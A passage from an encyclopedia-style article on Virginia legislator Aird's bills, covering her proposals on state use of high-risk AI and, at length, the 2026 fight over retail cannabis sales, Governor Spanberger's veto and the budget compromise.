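The legislature also passed her bills on standards for newborn care and on ending the use of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in firefighting materials at Richmond's airport. It killed her bill on evaluating local health directors, according to a later list from the Virginia Public Access Project.

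### Artificial intelligence in state government

Aird has introduced two bills on how government uses artificial intelligence (AI). The first, SB 487, became law in April 2024. It required the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study the use of AI by public bodies, such as state agencies and local governments, and to consider how to prevent unlawful discrimination. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 678* (2024) also required JCOTS to consider whether the state needed a separate AI commission.

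That September, Aird urged a subcommittee of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a fuller bill focused on state instead of local government, according to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024). Democratic Delegate Michelle Maldonado wanted rules for every industry. Ebbin, who chaired the subcommittee, asked staff to try merging the two proposals, but Aird and Maldonado introduced separate bills in 2025.

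Aird's SB 1214 covered high-risk AI systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people. It would have set requirements for state bodies that develop or use such systems, starting in July 2027, and required the state's chief information officer to write detailed policies. For local governments, it would have required only a study of whether they could comply. The Senate passed the bill 40–0. A House technology committee approved it 13–8, but it died in the House Appropriations Committee on 18 February 2025, according to Plural Policy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; development, deployment, and use by public bodies, report*.

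Maldonado's HB 2094 would have regulated private companies that develop or use high-risk AI. Unlike Aird's bill, it passed both chambers, but Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. VPAP lists no AI bill by Aird in 2026, when legislators put off most AI bills until 2027.

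## How did retail cannabis sales become law after Aird's bill was vetoed?

Governor Abigail Spanberger vetoed Aird's cannabis bill, SB 542, on 19 May 2026, along with an identical House bill, Delegate Paul Krizek's HB 642. Four weeks later the three Democrats agreed on a revised version, which the legislature put into the state budget. The budget became law on 29 June, and shops can start selling cannabis to adults on 1 July 2027.

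### Legal to own but not to buy

Since 2021, Virginians aged 21 or over have been allowed to carry up to an ounce (28 grams) of cannabis, grow four plants per household and give small amounts away. But only patients with a medical practitioner's certificate could legally buy it. The 2021 law also contained rules for shops, but a re-enactment clause, like the one the House later added to Aird's casino bill, required legislators to pass those rules again in 2022. They didn't do so after Republicans won the House.

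Krizek and Senator Aaron Rouse, another Democrat, got retail bills through the legislature in 2024 and 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed them both times.

In 2025 the legislature created a joint commission of ten delegates and senators to oversee the move to a retail market. Its members elected Krizek chair and Aird vice-chair, and met four times that year. *Joint Commission to Oversee the Transition of the Commonwealth*, by two legislative lawyers, Kindermann and Hatcher, reports that the 2026 bills drew on what the members heard.

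Some of that evidence supported Aird's later argument that the existing situation was dangerous. Michelle Peace, a forensic toxicologist, had found mould, yeast and faecal matter in cannabis and vaping products in Virginia. Other products had missing or false figures for THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. Another speaker estimated illegal sales in the state at $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

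Max Jackson, founder of the firm Cannabis Wise Guys, also argued to the commission that when states issue few licences, legal shops cannot match illegal sellers on price or access, according to the Joint Commission to Oversee the Transition of the Commonwealth into Cannabis Retail Market's *Report of the Joint Commission to Oversee the Transition of the Commonwealth* (2026). The number of shops became one of the main points in dispute with Spanberger.

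### The bill and the governor's rewrite

Aird introduced SB 542 on 13 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 17 February and the House on 4 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Cannabis control; establishes framework for creation of retail marijuana market, penalties, report* (2026). Negotiators then settled the chambers' differences. The Senate approved the final text 21–18 on 13 March, and the House approved it 64–32 on 14 March, the last day of the session. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *With Assembly passage, Virginia inches closer to cannabis retail sales* (2026) describes the Senate vote as party-line and the House vote as similarly partisan.

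The bill put the Cannabis Control Authority, the state agency that already regulated medical cannabis, in charge of licensing. The Outlaw Report's *Virginia Cannabis Authority sets aggressive timeline for adult-use market* lists the bill's deadlines: final rules by 1 September 2026, applications from the same day and the first licences by 1 December. Sales could start a month later. The bill would have taken effect on 1 July, so the agency would have had only two months under the new law to finish its rules.

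In April, Spanberger sent back a rewritten bill with 40 changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger vetoes marijuana market bill*. She moved the start of sales to July 2027 and cut the number of shops from 350 to 200. She also removed a passage describing the racial harm of cannabis prohibition.

Much of the rewrite dealt with punishment. Using cannabis in public would have become a misdemeanour instead of a civil offence with a $25 penalty. An 18-year-old caught with cannabis would have faced the most serious class of misdemeanour, with at least a $500 fine or 50 hours of community service, and would have lost their driving licence for at least six months. A first offender could have avoided a conviction by meeting certain conditions. Bringing 50 pounds or more into the state to sell would have become a felony punishable by 20 years to life in prison.

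Krizek objected that the changes would delay sales, raise barriers to entry and take away investment in small businesses. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 22 April the Senate voted 21–18 against the rewrite and the House declined to take it up. The original bill therefore went back to Spanberger to sign or veto.

### The veto and Aird's reply

Spanberger had indicated during her 2025 campaign that she would sign a retail cannabis bill, and she still supported the idea when she vetoed Aird's. She objected that the bill would create a market "without the timeline, structure, or resources to be successfully implemented", according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Issues Vetoes* (2026). She wanted inspections, testing and clear enforcement powers in place from the first day of sales, and she said Virginia should learn from other states.

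Aird and Krizek replied that the veto "ignores the reality that cannabis is already being sold every day across Virginia". They said it gave comfort to people who profited from illegal sales, and that its consequences belonged to "the governor and governor alone", according to Virginia Business' *Spanberger vetoes legislation for creating marijuana retail market* (2026). *Update* (2026), by Foley Hoag, a law firm with cannabis clients, also quotes them accusing leaders of "pretending to be outraged" by a market those leaders were choosing to ignore.

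Greg Habeeb, a lobbyist for the Virginia Cannabis Association, said some people in the industry felt that Spanberger's administration had not engaged early enough for legislators to address its concerns about the bill.

Spanberger had a good case on timing, since two months was very little time to write rules for a new industry. But that doesn't explain the tougher penalties, which would have applied however long regulators had to prepare. Aird's reply was a good argument against waiting indefinitely, but a weaker one against the delay in Spanberger's rewrite, which was only six months.

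Aird had no realistic chance of overriding the veto. An override takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, as JURIST's *Virginia Governor vetoes marijuana retail bills* explains, and SB 542 had passed the Senate with only 21 of 39 votes. Several news reports predicted that nothing more would happen until the 2027 session.

### The June agreement

The legislature was still in a special session because it had not finished the state budget. On the day of the veto, Habeeb suggested that the budget might offer another way to pass a cannabis law. On 16 June Spanberger, Aird and Krizek announced that they would use the budget for this purpose.

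Both chambers approved the budget, HB 30, within days. Spanberger returned it with minor amendments, which legislators accepted, and it became law on 29 June. Cannabis sales no longer needed a separate vote, so legislators who opposed them could stop them only by voting against the whole budget. Most of the cannabis provisions went into the Code of Virginia, the state's permanent collection of laws, so they will remain in force after the budget expires.

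The table compares the three versions. The first two columns follow the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2026), and the last follows Kindermann and Hatcher's staff briefing in *Cannabis in the Commonwealth* (2026).

| | Bill as passed, March | Governor's rewrite, April | Final law, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sales | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
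| Maximum number of shops | 350 before 2028 | 200 before 2029 | 350 |
| State cannabis tax | 6% | 6%, then 8% from 1 July 2029 | 6%, then 8% from 1 July 2029 |
| Amount an adult may carry | 2.5 ounces | 2 ounces | 2 ounces |
| Penalty for first public use | Civil, $25 | Class 4 misdemeanour | Civil, up to $250 |

The final law has Spanberger's start date, tax rates and possession limit, which is still double the old one. Aird and Krizek kept their limit of 350 shops, although the law sets no end date for it. They also kept a first offence of public use out of the criminal courts. People under 21 caught with cannabis still face a $25 civil fine and compulsory treatment or education, according to the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation.

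Another compromise concerned money for communities harmed by past drug enforcement. SB 542 would have given 30% of the state's net profits from cannabis to a fund for those communities, 40% to early childhood programmes, 25% to addiction treatment and 5% to public health. Spanberger's rewrite removed these percentages, and the final law also omits them. The law names similar purposes and adds schools, but the amounts will be set in future budgets. Aird and Krizek won back a rule that sends 75% of the first year's annual licence fees to a loan fund for disadvantaged cannabis businesses.

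Aird benefited from legislators' refusal in April to accept Spanberger's rewrite of her bill. The final law allows more shops and sets lighter penalties than the rewrite did, and sales will still start on the date Spanberger proposed. The refusal was risky, though, because legislators would have had no law at all if the budget deal had failed.

Aird called the result "a smarter and safer path forward" in the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger, Senator Aird, & Delegate Krizek Announce Agreement* (2026). She argued that legal cannabis had to be cheap enough and easy enough to find to compete with illegal sellers. The tax rates fit that aim fairly well. Cities and counties must add their own tax of 1% to 3.5%, which brings the total to between 7% and 9.5% at first, plus ordinary sales tax. They can't ban the shops, although the 2025 bills would have let them hold referendums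 on a ban.

### Objections from both sides

Opponents of legal sales had welcomed the veto. Kevin Sabet, who leads the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, praised Spanberger for refusing a "new Big Tobacco" and warned about high-potency THC, according to Fox 5 DC's *Spanberger vetoes cannabis retail market and prescription drug pricing bills*. Many Republican legislators also raised health and safety concerns.

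Youngkin had made his fullest case against legal sales in his 2024 veto statement, published by the Office of the Governor. He said states with legal sales had seen harm to children, more violent crime, worse mental health and more dangerous roads, and that these harms cost far more than the tax revenue. He also argued that legal shops do not eliminate illegal sellers.

That last point is a problem for Aird's case, which depends on legal shops drawing customers away from the illegal market. Virginia can't test this before July 2027. Peace's findings that existing products are often unsafe or mislabelled are a good reason to sell tested ones, but they don't show how many buyers would switch. The state expects about $51 million in cannabis and sales tax revenue in the first year, according to ABC News' *Virginia to allow recreational marijuana be sold in retail stores* (2026). That forecast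 doesn't include the social costs that worried Youngkin.

Many supporters of legal sales disliked the tenfold increase in the fine for public use. Virginia had legalised possession partly because police and courts had punished Black residents disproportionately for cannabis, and advocates feared the larger fine would do the same. Marijuana Justice, a Richmond group that had also condemned the veto, asked Spanberger to reconsider. Its leader, Chelsea Higgs Wise, still called the law an exciting development. Virginia NORML, which lobbies for legalisation, called the agreement "an important step", as NORML's *Virginia* (2026) reports.

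Aird said the agreement "avoids criminalizing adult use". This is mostly right, but a third offence of using cannabis in public is a misdemeanour, as is a first offence of selling it without a licence.

The new law ended an exemption for hemp businesses on 15 August 2026. Until then, Virginia had allowed hemp products with more than two milligrams of THC per package if they contained 25 times as much CBD, a related substance that does not intoxicate. Some companies sued, but a federal judge refused on 14 August to block the change.

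### Preparing for July 2027

The Cannabis Control Authority has to write the detailed rules, choose the licence holders and inspect them. The budget raised the agency's funding for the year to June 2027 from $6.2 million to $24.6 million. It also provided for 99 posts and an interest-free state loan of up to $15 million, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Retail Cannabis Market and Enforcement* (2026). Another of Aird's 2026 bills, SB 543, became law separately. It lets the agency seize unlicensed sellers' stock and order them to stop selling, and it requires licensed shops to display a decal that customers can check electronically.

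The agency must finish its rules by 1 February 2027 and can start taking applications from that date. CannDelta's *Virginia CANNABIS LICENSES*, a page from a consultancy that sells help with applications, reports that draft rules came out in September 2026. If qualified applicants outnumber the licences, a lottery will decide who gets them.

Some businesses have a separate route into the market:

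- Virginia's five medical cannabis producers can sell to all adults if they each pay $10 million.
- Established hemp companies can compete for up to 20 growing and processing licences, with a one-time fee of $500,000.
- Small farmers, hemp businesses and "impact" applicants can seek up to 100 microbusiness licences, which may cover growing, processing and selling at one site.

Impact applicants are businesses owned and controlled mainly by people from heavily policed or poor areas. The owners must also meet one of six other tests, such as a past cannabis conviction or military service. They get preference in licensing and can pay lower fees, but they can't sell a controlling stake for five years, with limited exceptions for family. Krizek said the agreement would protect them from predatory investors.

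Aird now chairs the joint commission, which had until 1 November 2026 to recommend how to divide the profits. It must report a year later on whether to allow cannabis use on shop premises and cannabis sales at events such as farmers' markets.

In December 2026, small operators and advocates were asking for more time, but the state kept the July 2027 start date, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *State won’t delay July 2027 recreational marijuana sales despite concerns* (2026). New businesses may have as little as two months between receiving a licence and the first day of sales, while the medical producers already have crops and shops. There are also doubts about whether growers can supply enough cannabis at the start. Aird's original bill could have left new businesses even less time, because it allowed sales to begin one month after the December deadline for the first licences.
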